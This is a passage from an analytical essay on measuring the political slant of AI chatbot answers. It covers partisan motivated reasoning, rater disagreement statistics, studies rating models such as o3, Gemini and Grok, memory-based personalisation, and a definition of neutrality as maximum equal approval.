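- They thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it.
- They were more likely to say that protesters in a video met the legal definition of intimidation when they opposed the protesters' cause.

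Someone may reasonably expect the other party to cheat more often, but the same trick is no worse when that party uses it. Ditto et al. also described results of this kind to 401 Americans, and over 90% called them evidence of bias, whatever their own politics. This shows that people disapprove of the pattern, but not what causes it.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that random assignment can isolate the effect of a motive only if it changes nothing else that affects people's reasoning. Switching a study's result also changes how surprising it is, and changing a policy's sponsor gives readers information about the policy. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier research doesn't justify treating partisan motivated reasoning as pervasive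 or inevitable.

The same objection applies to tests that show the company's name to some raters and hide it from others. If Republicans see more slant in an answer when it is labelled as ChatGPT's, the label may have triggered partisan loyalty. But the label is also evidence of how ChatGPT usually answers, and an honest rater could use that evidence too.

### Tests that hold beliefs or information fixed

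One solution is to create the loyalty in the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment by Tyler Hubeny and colleagues with over 600 Americans. Participants took a fake personality test and were then told they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had actually assigned them at random, so the teams should have had similar knowledge of the two countries. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" as true or false, and they more readily accepted those that flattered their own team. Differences in earlier knowledge can't explain this, so it is good evidence that motive alone can shift a judgment, even when the loyalty is minutes old and almost meaningless.

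Another approach is to give people evidence whose content offers no clue to its reliability. Little and Nunnari describe a 2024 study by Michael Thaler in which people first gave a number they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message of unknown reliability saying that the truth was higher or lower. Neither message should have seemed more believable, since people considered both possibilities equally likely. But they trusted the message more when it pointed in the direction they preferred.

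Little and Nunnari wanted a test for motivated reasoning that would work with ordinary political information. They relied on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief. Order should affect motivated reasoners' final beliefs, because they can only twist an argument to suit their party if they already know its position.

In one experiment, Americans read about real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They saw an endorsement from one party's politicians and reasons for or against the proposition, in random order. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. Participants also found reasons more persuasive when these matched their party's position. They seem to have used the endorsement as information, though many researchers would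 have taken both results as signs of motivated reasoning. The evidence against motivated reasoning is that endorsements had no more influence when they came first, and that participants were no better at remembering the reasons that suited their party.

In the second experiment, which left out the parties, participants were told to argue for or against a proposition, chosen at random. Those who learned their position only after reading the information still shifted towards it. Among them, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% when participants knew their position before reading, because having a case to make changed how they read the information.

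The results of the team experiment and the ballot experiment look inconsistent, possibly because hardly anyone knows how many Nobel Prizes Greece has won, so a slight preference could determine their guess, whereas the ballot experiment supplied relevant facts. Raters' work is more like the first ballot experiment, since they have the full text of an answer and are usually evaluating it rather than arguing. But they might read the answer as advocates if a company recruits them to speak for conservatives or liberals, or has them write a case for their rating.

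A company could also run the order test itself by telling half the raters which system wrote an answer before they read it, and the other half after they read it but before they rate it. If the system's name has the same effect either way, raters are probably treating it as information. If it has more effect when it comes first, it has changed how they read the text.

### Paying for correct answers

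Partisans give different answers even to questions of fact. During Bill Clinton's first term, the federal deficit fell from $255 billion to $22 billion. When a national survey asked about the deficit in 1996, 39% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans knew that it had fallen. *A Gap in Our Understanding?* (Roush and Sood, 2022) reviews two studies from 2015 in which offering people small payments for correct answers to political questions reduced the gaps between the parties.

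Paying people for correct answers could shrink partisan gaps by making them think more carefully, which would weaken motivated reasoning. Alternatively, people may have known the unwelcome answer all along and given the other one to show support for their party. In a 2018 study, partisan gaps also shrank when people could express their party loyalty before answering other questions, which supports the second explanation. A rater with this motive might privately think an answer fair and still mark it as biased to send the company a message. Payment should not affect honest differences in prior belief, since neither mechanism involves them.

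The gaps were also smaller than many political scientists had assumed. Across 187 factual questions from 47 surveys, Roush and Sood found an average gap of about six percentage points, and in nearly a third of cases partisans knew less than their opponents about facts that suited their own party. Vague response options made the gaps larger, because people could interpret them to suit themselves. The average gap was 15 points for questions about how "the economy" was doing, which they analysed separately because the term is vague. A question such as "How biased is this answer?" is at least as vague.

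### What raters do with the text

Even if a motive or an earlier belief starts the disagreement, it has to affect the rating somehow. Kathleen Schmitt, Albert Gunther and Janice Liebhart tested three possible routes in *Why Partisans See Mass Media as Biased* (2004). They are easiest to see with a supporter of the death penalty who thinks answer B is unfair:

- Selective memory: the rater remembers the lines about wrongful convictions better than the lines about justice for victims.
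- Selective categorisation: the rater counts a sentence that others find neutral, such as "People weigh these concerns differently", as a point for abolition.
- Different standards: the rater agrees that B presents both cases, but thinks the case for abolition too weak to deserve equal space.

The researchers gave 150 supporters and opponents of genetically modified food a text on the subject. They found signs of both selective categorisation and different standards, but only selective categorisation explained why the two sides saw the text as hostile. It could also explain why students in the Beirut study disagreed about how many references to Israel were favourable, although memory could have produced that disagreement too. Memory probably matters even less for AI answers, since raters can reread the text as they rate it.

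Asking more specific questions may not remove the disagreement. If raters categorise sentences differently, disagreeing over which side each one helps, they may give different answers to "How many arguments favour abolition?" as well as to "Is this fair?"

Raters also find it hard to judge the quality of an argument separately from its conclusion. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann on claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." Some of the arguments had strong statistical or causal evidence, and others were circular or appealed to tradition or popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. In the last experiment, some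 left-wing and right-wing arguments used nearly the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions, and each side still preferred its own version.

Raters may favor answers they agree with because of motive, prior belief or both, as the dispute over matched information shows. Either way, a company faces the same practical problem. In Anthropic's evaluation, an AI grader judges whether two answers on opposite sides have equally strong evidence. If human raters did this instead, many would find the evidence stronger in the answer they agreed with, even if the system being tested had put the same effort into both.

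### Anchoring vignettes

Finally, raters may perceive the same slant but report it differently. One rater may save the ends of the scale for propaganda, while another uses them freely. If the cautious raters were mostly in one party, the parties would seem to disagree.

Survey researchers check for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of made-up cases that every respondent rates along with the real ones. Suppose raters use the same scale as before, from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), and first rate two invented answers, one giving only the Democratic case and the other only the Republican case.

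| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette with only the Democratic case | −1 | −3 |
| Vignette with only the Republican case | +1 | +3 |
| Real answer X | −1 | −3 |
| Real answer Y | −1 | 0 |

The raters' scores for X are two points apart, but they agree about X because both place it level with the Democratic vignette. Their scores for Y are only one point apart, but they disagree about Y because Rater 1 places it level with the Democratic vignette and Rater 2 places it halfway between the two vignettes.

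Jessee (2020), in *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, used vignettes to correct for differences in how Americans use the scale when they rate how liberal or conservative politicians, parties and the Supreme Court are. A standard method from 1977 had corrected for scale use by assuming that everyone perceives a given politician identically, which rules out real disagreement. Vignettes make that assumption unnecessary. Jessee found that most of the variation in ratings came from differences in perception, not from how people used the scale. After the correction, Democrats and Republicans still differed strongly about Democratic politicians and the Supreme Court, but not significantly about Republican politicians or the Republican Party.

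This makes it unlikely that partisans disagree about AI answers only because they use the rating scale differently, though judging a politician's ideology is a different task from judging a text's slant. It also suggests that the size of the disagreement may depend on what people are rating.

The method assumes that everyone perceives the vignettes alike, but partisans might perceive a one-sided text about abortion differently. If Republicans see both the vignettes and the real answers as half a point more hostile than they are, the correction will remove that half point and treat it as a difference in how they use the rating scale. Plain descriptions, such as "an answer that gives three arguments for a ban and one against", might be safer vignettes than sample answers.

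### Choosing a remedy

If raters are cheering for their side or reasoning carelessly, a company can pay them for accuracy, but only where there is an agreed correct rating, which slant on a contested question lacks. The company could instead pay raters to predict how people on the other side will rate the answer, and then check those predictions. Little and Nunnari used a similar paid question, about how many members of the participant's own party would support a proposition. Paying for predictions rewards raters for considering how the answer looks to others, but it no longer measures how slanted the raters themselves find it.

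If raters disagree because of their prior beliefs, more money won't help, because both raters in the worked example were already doing their best. They need more shared evidence. A company could show them the system's answers to the same request from each side, or a batch of its answers on many topics, so that they rely less on what they have heard about the company.

When raters disagree over standards, they need a checklist of observable features. The company asks them whether an answer contains an argument for each side, rather than whether it is fair, and decides separately what a fair answer should contain. The Washington Post tested AI models this way in June 2026. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked the phrases that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position, and sorted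 each answer as left only, right only or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of left-only answers, at 7%. Even Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk promotes as "anti-woke", gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, according to The Decoder.

The sorting was very consistent. When the Post asked each question five times and had a small AI model sort the answers, the model agreed with the reporter 98% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, the replication described earlier, used another model, which matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. Agreement was much higher than the 85% among Anthropic's human graders, though the tasks differed and the Post did not have Democrats and Republicans sort the same answers separately. Very short answers are also easy to sort. When the replication had two models sort its own answers, they disagreed mostly about those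 written without the word limit. One of the models counted an answer as covering both sides if it mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence.

A checklist also leaves its writer to settle the dispute over standards. One question the Post asked was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which the Post counted as balance. The replication argues that an answer that only opposes conquest isn't left-wing, because most Republicans oppose it too. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. Both accept the Post's description of the answers but dispute its standard for balance.

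The Post's categories also leave out which side an answer prefers. In the replication, with the Post's background instructions and the fringe questions removed, 81% of GPT-5.5's answers included arguments from both sides. But when AI graders looked for any preference between the sides, they found at least a slight lean to the left in 73% of the answers. A checklist could cover preferences that are easy to observe, such as whether an answer recommends a policy or gives one side the last word. Whether an answer takes an argument seriously is harder to turn into a yes-or-no item, and raters on opposite sides are likely to disagree about it.

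## Whether Democrats and Republicans agree about the slant of AI answers

Democrats and Republicans can agree about an AI answer in several senses. An individual Democrat and an individual Republican may give it the same label. The parties' average ratings may be close even though many individuals disagree. Or both parties may think the answer leans left but differ about how far. The main study of AI answers compares party averages, while earlier studies of news often compare individuals, so their results can look more contradictory than they are.

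### Measuring agreement

Two people who label texts at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this. Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers as slanted or not slanted. Each calls 50 of them slanted, and they give 70 the same label. If they had handed out their labels at random, they would both have said "slanted" about 25 answers and "not slanted" about another 25, so luck alone would produce agreement on 50. Then:

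kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

The raters were expected to agree 50 times by chance. They reached 20 of the other 50 possible agreements. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to more than two raters, and it doesn't require the same people to rate every text.

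Correcting for chance agreement matters most when raters use one label nearly all the time. Anthropic's human graders agreed 85% of the time. If each grader had called half the pairs even-handed, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. If each had called 90% even-handed, chance agreement would be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and kappa would be only 0.17.

Party averages can match even when kappa is zero. Suppose that for every answer in a batch, 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans say that it favours Democrats, and the rest say that it favours neither side. The party averages are identical, but a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican give the same reply only 52% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Averaging cancels out individual differences that have nothing to do with party. This makes averages useful for scoring an answer, but any two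 raters may still disagree about an answer that both parties, on average, see as slanted to the left.

Even when their average ratings differ, Democrats and Republicans may still agree on which way an answer leans, or on which answers lean further than others. The table applies the earlier hostile shift model to three invented answers, with a shift of 0.5 in each party. A negative number means the answer is rated as favouring Democrats.

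| Answer's slant | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | Yes |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.8 | No |
| +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 | Yes |

Democrats' and Republicans' ratings are a full point apart on each of the three answers, but both parties rank the answers in the same order. In this example, a company could ask raters from either party which of two draft models leans further left. To find out whether a model leans left at all, it would need to know what counts as neutral, and the parties disagree about that.

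### News articles as a baseline

People rated news for bias long before chatbots existed. In *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Ceren Budak, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao used crowdsourced ratings of articles to measure the bias of news outlets. An outlet's score combines many ratings, so one careless or partisan rating has little effect on it, but getting raters to agree about a single sentence is harder.

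For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) recruited 784 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to label 1,700 news sentences as biased or impartial. Ten people judged each sentence without knowing which outlet had published it. The instructions explained how to recognise bias and told annotators to set aside their own preferences. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.21. If they had used the two labels equally often, this would mean two annotators agreed about a sentence roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 149 sentences, neither label received a majority.

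Annotators with similar politics agreed with each other more, especially liberals. If carelessness and the difficulty of the task were the only causes, disagreement should have been about as common within political groups as between them. However, the payment scheme may have pulled people towards the liberal view. Annotators earned a small bonus for each word they marked as biased if somebody else had also marked it, and paid a small penalty if nobody else had. Since liberals were the largest group in the pool, the safest way to earn the bonus was to mark what a liberal would mark.

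For *In Plain Sight* (2019), Fan, White and colleagues gave their annotators more context. They collected articles about the same 100 events from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, and hid the outlets' names. Two annotators separately marked passages that seemed likely to sway readers for or against a main person or group in the story, then met to settle their differences.

Before these meetings, the annotators mostly marked different passages. Their overlap, scored from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.34 for slanted choices of information and 0.14 for slanted wording. But when both annotators marked the same passage, they nearly always agreed about whom it targeted (kappa 0.92) and whether it was favourable or unfavourable (kappa 0.84). These were probably the most obvious cases, but the annotators still had much more trouble agreeing on whether a passage was biased than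 on which way it leaned.

Some of the trouble came from the annotators' own politics. They sometimes marked a sentence as negatively biased because it mentioned a policy they disliked. A liberal might mark a sentence that only reported a politician's support for an anti-abortion law, though the politician might be proud of that support. Discussing these cases helped, as did checking the other two articles about the event. If another outlet had included the same detail, the annotators usually treated it as relevant background.

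After the meetings, each annotator's original marks overlapped with the final set at 0.70 for information and 0.56 for wording. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the discussions worked, but some increase in overlap was inevitable because the annotators built the final set from those marks.

The annotators did much better when they compared whole articles. They ranked the three articles about each event from liberal to conservative and contradicted the outlets' reputations in only 17 of the 100 cases. So people who can't agree on which sentences are biased may still agree on which text leans further left.

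### Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used both comparison and averaging in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics including gun control, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of the answers, an average of 18 each. The researchers also asked participants what else they would ask an AI, and added some of these questions to the study.

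Participants saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They answered the question about party slant described earlier. With the names hidden, a company's reputation can't easily explain why its models scored differently from a competitor's. A drawback of pairing is that a model's score depends partly on the other models in the study. An answer that politely recommends abolishing the death penalty may seem neutral beside one that calls executions barbaric, but slanted beside one that presents the arguments on both sides.

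The answers also differed somewhat from what a ChatGPT user would see. Schaul reports that the researchers told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not give "the essay" a title. The Washington Post later copied these instructions, but with a shorter word limit. In the replication of the Post's test described earlier, one-sided answers were much less common without the instructions.

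Raters judged OpenAI the most slanted company. Fox Business reports that its o3 model had an average score of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. Raters saw a Democratic slant in o3's answers on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Raters saw a Democratic slant in its answers on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

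The questions suggest that each judgment counts as −1, 0 or +1. If so, raters could disagree a lot and still produce o3's score. For example, they could see a Democratic slant in 40% of judgments, a Republican slant in 23% and neither in 37%. Two judgments picked at random would then match only 35% of the time. With thousands of judgments per model, a small average slant can be statistically clear even if raters often contradict each other.

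Harrison reports that, on average, Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger. For 18 of the 30 questions, members of both parties thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left.

These counts of companies seem to describe the direction of the average ratings, some of which were not clearly different from zero. Across all raters, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's perceived slant was four times Google's. Both Democrats and Republicans rated the models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as having the second-strongest left-wing slant, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. This shared ranking is better evidence of agreement than both parties seeing some slant, because it reflects how they ordered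 the companies as well as which direction of slant they saw.

Raters responded to what the answers said about the death penalty and didn't simply call everything an AI wrote left-wing. They thought an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba leaned left. It argued for abolition because executions allow no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. They called Gemini's answer neutral; it gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that raters thought the answer from Amazon's Nova leaned fairly far to the right.

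#### Asking the models to be neutral

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers, which used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Raters saw less slant in these answers, thought they were of higher quality and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

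The hostile shift model instead predicts that if the instruction moves an answer's slant from −0.4 to 0, both parties' ratings will move by 0.4, and Democrats will begin to see the answer as leaning Republican. Democrats may have reacted less because many of them already saw little slant, which left little room to rate the answers as more neutral. Alternatively, phrases such as "both sides" may have reassured Republicans that the writer wasn't hostile to them, in which case the instruction would have reduced their hostile shift as well as the slant. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the reassuring phrases to a one-sided answer without changing its arguments.

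Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted. Democrats and Republicans did, however, rate answers slanted toward their own party higher than raters from the other party did. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an AI that echoes their politics.

This result could also reflect how much raters liked the answers overall. If ratings of bias and approval move together, as they did in the survey by Stray and colleagues, a rater who likes an answer because it is clear may be more inclined to call it unslanted. This is less of a problem for the experiment with the neutrality instruction, because the researchers changed the text themselves and both slant and quality ratings changed in response. But the instruction may also have made the answers more thorough as well as more neutral.

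#### The rerun in late summer 2025

The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Raters scored all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they put Musk's Grok furthest to the left. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did in every model. Democrats saw left-wing slant in three of the five models that Hall compares by party.

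This resembles the relative form of the hostile media effect, but for two of the five models, Democrats did not share the Republicans' view that the answers leaned left.

Grok looked very different in automated tests from the same period. In Anthropic's evaluation of November 2025, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, compared with 94% for Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5, according to Fortune (2025). The two results can both be true because a model can answer Anthropic's paired requests equally well and still take a side on a single open question, the kind the American study used.

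### How newer models score

OpenAI, Google and xAI have since replaced the models in these studies, so the scores describe AI answers as of 2025. In ratings published in May 2026, Stray and colleagues found that people on the liberal side still approved of the default answers from newer GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models more than people on the conservative side did. This was not true of Grok's default answers.

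The Washington Post's test of June 2026 reused Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions, but not their panel of raters. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full breakdown, and The Decoder identifies most of the versions:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
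| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok and Gemini have the same small average lean: for each, the share of left-only answers exceeds the share of right-only answers by seven percentage points. Mediaite calls them "by far the most balanced" of the six models. But Gemini presented both sides nearly every time, while Grok took one side in almost three quarters of its answers and switched sides from topic to topic. On transgender rights, for example, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments. It is balanced only if its answers to different questions are allowed to cancel out. A person who asks one question is much more likely to get a one-sided answer from Grok than from Gemini, and an average over 30 topics can't show this. The same problem can occur with averages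 of human ratings, which is why the topic counts for o3 and Gemini are useful.

Raters put Grok to the left of its competitors in 2025, but later evidence also makes it risky to assume that today's raters would. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The researchers required each model to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. However, nobody rated these answers for slant, and the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when asked the same question directly.

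### From shared perception to real slant

People often take the agreement between the parties as proof that the models really lean left. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Democrats and Republicans both report, on average, that the answers favour Democrats.
2. Hostile perception would push the parties apart. It would lead Republicans to see a Democratic slant and Democrats to see a Republican one.
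3. Nothing else would lead Democrats to report a Democratic slant that isn't there.
4. So the answers favour Democrats.

The argument doesn't require both parties to have the same hostile shift. Let *t* be the answer's slant, and let *h*<sub>D</sub> and *h*<sub>R</sub> be the shifts of Democrats and Republicans. In the earlier model:

Democrats' rating = *t* + *h*<sub>D</sub>

Republicans' rating = *t* − *h*<sub>R</sub>

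If neither shift is negative, the slant must be in the range from the Republicans' rating to the Democrats' rating. For example, if Republicans give a model −0.5 and Democrats give it −0.1, the whole range is below zero, so the model leans left whatever the exact shifts. If Democrats give it +0.1 instead, the range includes zero, and we can't tell from the ratings whether the model leans at all.

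Democrats' ratings are therefore the decisive evidence on whether a model leans left. Republicans' ratings alone would prove little, because hostile perception could account for all of the slant they report. In the rerun, the argument holds for the three models in which Democrats saw a left-wing slant but fails for the other two.

#### When the shift runs the other way

The calculation holds only if Democrats don't see the answers as friendlier than they are. Suppose an answer is neutral, but Democrats see it as 0.2 points friendlier to them than it is, and Republicans have an ordinary hostile shift of 0.4. Democrats will rate it −0.2 and Republicans −0.4, so both parties will report a left-wing slant in a neutral text.

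This could happen if raters saw an AI's reply to one person as friendly to their own view, as some of Gunther and Schmitt's partisans saw the student's essay. Raters from both parties might also have heard that chatbots lean left and relied on that expectation when an answer was ambiguous. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove that expectation, because it is about AI in general.

However, a belief about AI in general should affect the ratings of every model. It can't easily explain why the same raters, who saw no model names, gave o3 −0.17 and Gemini −0.02, or why Nova's answer on the death penalty seemed right-wing to them. The evidence that o3 leaned further left than Gemini is therefore stronger than the evidence about how far either was from zero. Hall makes a similar distinction when he suggests comparing the relative bias of different answers.

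There is also some direct evidence that people notice deliberate slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested one chatbot built to lean left and another built to lean right, and asked participants how far the bot's politics were from their own. Most participants recognised which way their bot leaned, and they reported a smaller distance when it shared their politics. But replies from the matched and mismatched groups overlapped a good deal, so single judgments of slant are unreliable. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person with the mismatched bot reported the larger distance more often than the person with the matched bot did, by 29 percentage points.

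#### Recognising a position without objecting to it

A Democrat who reads an answer in favour of abolishing the death penalty may say that it favours Democrats because they often hold that position, without thinking the answer is unfair. Democratic raters may have been identifying the politics of an answer while Republican raters were complaining about it.

The study's wording makes this less likely. Raters had to say that at least one answer was biased before they gave a direction, so a Democrat who saw no bias in either could have chosen "neither". But someone asked which of two answers is more biased may still choose the one that takes a clearer position.

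The objection weakens the conclusion that Democrats and Republicans agree the models treat Republicans unfairly more than it weakens the conclusion that they agree the answers are slanted. If slant means that a text favours one side, a Democrat who recognises a Democratic position has detected slant, but may not think it unfair. Headlines about both parties seeing "bias" could refer to either kind of agreement.

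Researchers could test whether Democrats and Republicans agree about an AI answer's slant by asking raters separately which party it favours and whether it is fair to the other side. If both groups say that an answer favours Democrats, but Democrats call it fair and Republicans call it unfair, they agree about its slant but have different standards of fairness.

#### Facts that sound partisan

An answer may also seem to lean left because it reports a fact that Democrats mention more often. If economists mostly agree that a tariff raises prices, an answer that says so may sound Democratic to everyone while a Republican president is defending tariffs. Raters from both parties would then agree that the answer leans left, but only because it reported the evidence.

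Hall replies that he and his colleagues chose contentious topics without a clear right answer. The death penalty fits that description well, but tariffs and relations with Russia fit it less well, since people disagree about them partly because they expect different consequences. Hall also recognises the general problem, and told Harrison that his team plans to study questions where the facts are clear and that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might strike people as biased.

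Accuracy doesn't settle whether an answer is slanted, since one true sentence about other democracies was enough to tilt the balanced answer B. If an answer leans left because it omits the other side's best evidence, the developer can add that evidence. But if the evidence itself leans left, the developer can make the answer look neutral only by making it less informative.

A developer could find out which of these applies by showing one group of raters only an answer's factual statements and another group the same statements followed by the answer's recommendation. If only the second group sees a slant, the facts didn't cause it.

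#### The choice of topics

An overall claim about a model's political lean depends on the questions asked. Stray and colleagues found that the direction varied by issue, and on a few issues most models' default answers leaned conservative. A question list with more of those issues would make the models look less liberal.

The choice of topics matters far more for some models than for others. Raters saw a Democratic slant in o3's answers on 27 topics and a Republican slant on none. Reversing that count would require adding 28 topics on which raters saw a Republican slant, nearly doubling the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had six topics on one side and three on the other, so adding four to the smaller side would reverse its count. The choice of topics is therefore unlikely to explain o3's result, but it could easily explain Gemini's small lean.

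The wording of the options also matters, as the dispute over the military conquest question showed. Human ratings have an advantage over a checklist here, because Republican raters can decide that a supposedly right-wing option doesn't represent their party's views. But the ratings don't remove the problem completely, since someone still chose to ask about conquest rather than, say, whether the government should cut regulation.

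#### The midpoint of opinion

Raters judge an answer against their idea of the political centre, which varies between countries and over time. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, and Schaul notes that most Americans have supported it for decades. In a country where hardly anyone defends executions, the same answers might seem unremarkable. If Republicans take up a policy they used to oppose, an old answer criticising it may begin to look Democratic.

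Even within one country, the political centre could be the midpoint between the two parties' platforms or the opinion of the average voter. On the death penalty, a two-sided answer gives the minority view as much space as the majority view. Some supporters of executions may consider this neutral, while others may think the majority view deserves more space.

Hall and his colleagues accept that the centre moves, and they hope companies will keep measuring perceptions and adjust their models as political norms change. But if a model's score moves from −0.10 to −0.15 between two surveys, the company needs to know whether the model or the public has changed. It could include the same old answers in each survey, much as researchers use anchoring vignettes. If the old answers' scores have also moved by −0.05, the raters' centre has probably shifted and the model hasn't.

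So the slant that both parties perceive depends on American opinion at the time as well as on the text. In 2025, o3 did tend to give answers that Americans of both parties associated with Democrats, and none of these objections explains that pattern away. The objections do weaken stronger claims, such as that o3 was unfair to Republicans or misrepresented the evidence.

### When Democrats and Republicans get different answers

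In the studies of agreement, members of both parties read the same texts, but ordinary users may not. ChatGPT can use earlier conversations in later answers, so a Democrat and a Republican who compare their impressions of it could be judging different answers.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a study of 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each participant asked the same questions about the election in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Answers vary a little even without memory, so the researchers measured that variation by comparing the two memory-off answers. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory had been on.

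With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is less than a tenth of a point on the scale. The judges found only two open endorsements in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

A shift this small is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between the parties, and it would make that disagreement look smaller. If Republicans have a hostile shift of 0.5 and personalisation moves their answers 0.08 points towards the Republican side, they will rate those answers as 0.42 points further from their side than the unpersonalised answer really is. If the same happens to Democrats, the two parties' ratings will be slightly closer together than if both had read identical text.

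AI judges made this measurement, however, and Grimmer told Fox Business that models can't assess bias the way his human respondents could. Human raters might see a larger difference between the personalised answers, or none. To find out, researchers could show the answers ChatGPT wrote for each participant to members of both parties.

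## Neutrality defined as equal approval from opposing sides

A score for party slant needs a zero point, and people disagree about where it lies. Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by asking people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer. They define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible while both sides approve of it equally, a standard they call maximum equal approval.

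Stray (2025) had proposed the idea a year earlier in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Wikipedia's editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their views, even if they still disagree with each other.

Stray considered a simpler definition, in which a neutral AI never changes anyone's political views. In a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could train a model not to have this effect, but the model would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might change a user's mind.

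### The definition

Let *x* be a user's question and *y* a possible answer. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the two sides' approval of that answer, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 with both sides and another scores 0.5 with the first side and 0.6 with the second. The first answer is off the frontier, because switching to the second would please one side more at no cost to the other. The neutral answer, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance between the sides:

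*y*\* = the answer on the frontier with the lowest *f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>)

Stray and colleagues consider three versions of *f*:

- the difference between the scores, |*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>|, which they use for their main results
- the ratio of the scores, |log(*s*<sub>1</sub> / *s*<sub>2</sub>)|
- the lower of the two scores with a minus sign, −min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>), so that the best answer is the one that does most for the less satisfied side

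All three lead to the same point if the frontier has no gaps and each side has some answers that it likes more than the other side does. Moving along the frontier from the answers side 1 likes more to the answers side 2 likes more, side 1's score minus side 2's changes from positive to negative, so it must pass through zero. It can do this only once, because if one answer scored 0.5 with both sides and another scored 0.6 with both, everyone would prefer the second, and the first wouldn't be on the frontier. Several different texts could still earn the same pair of scores.

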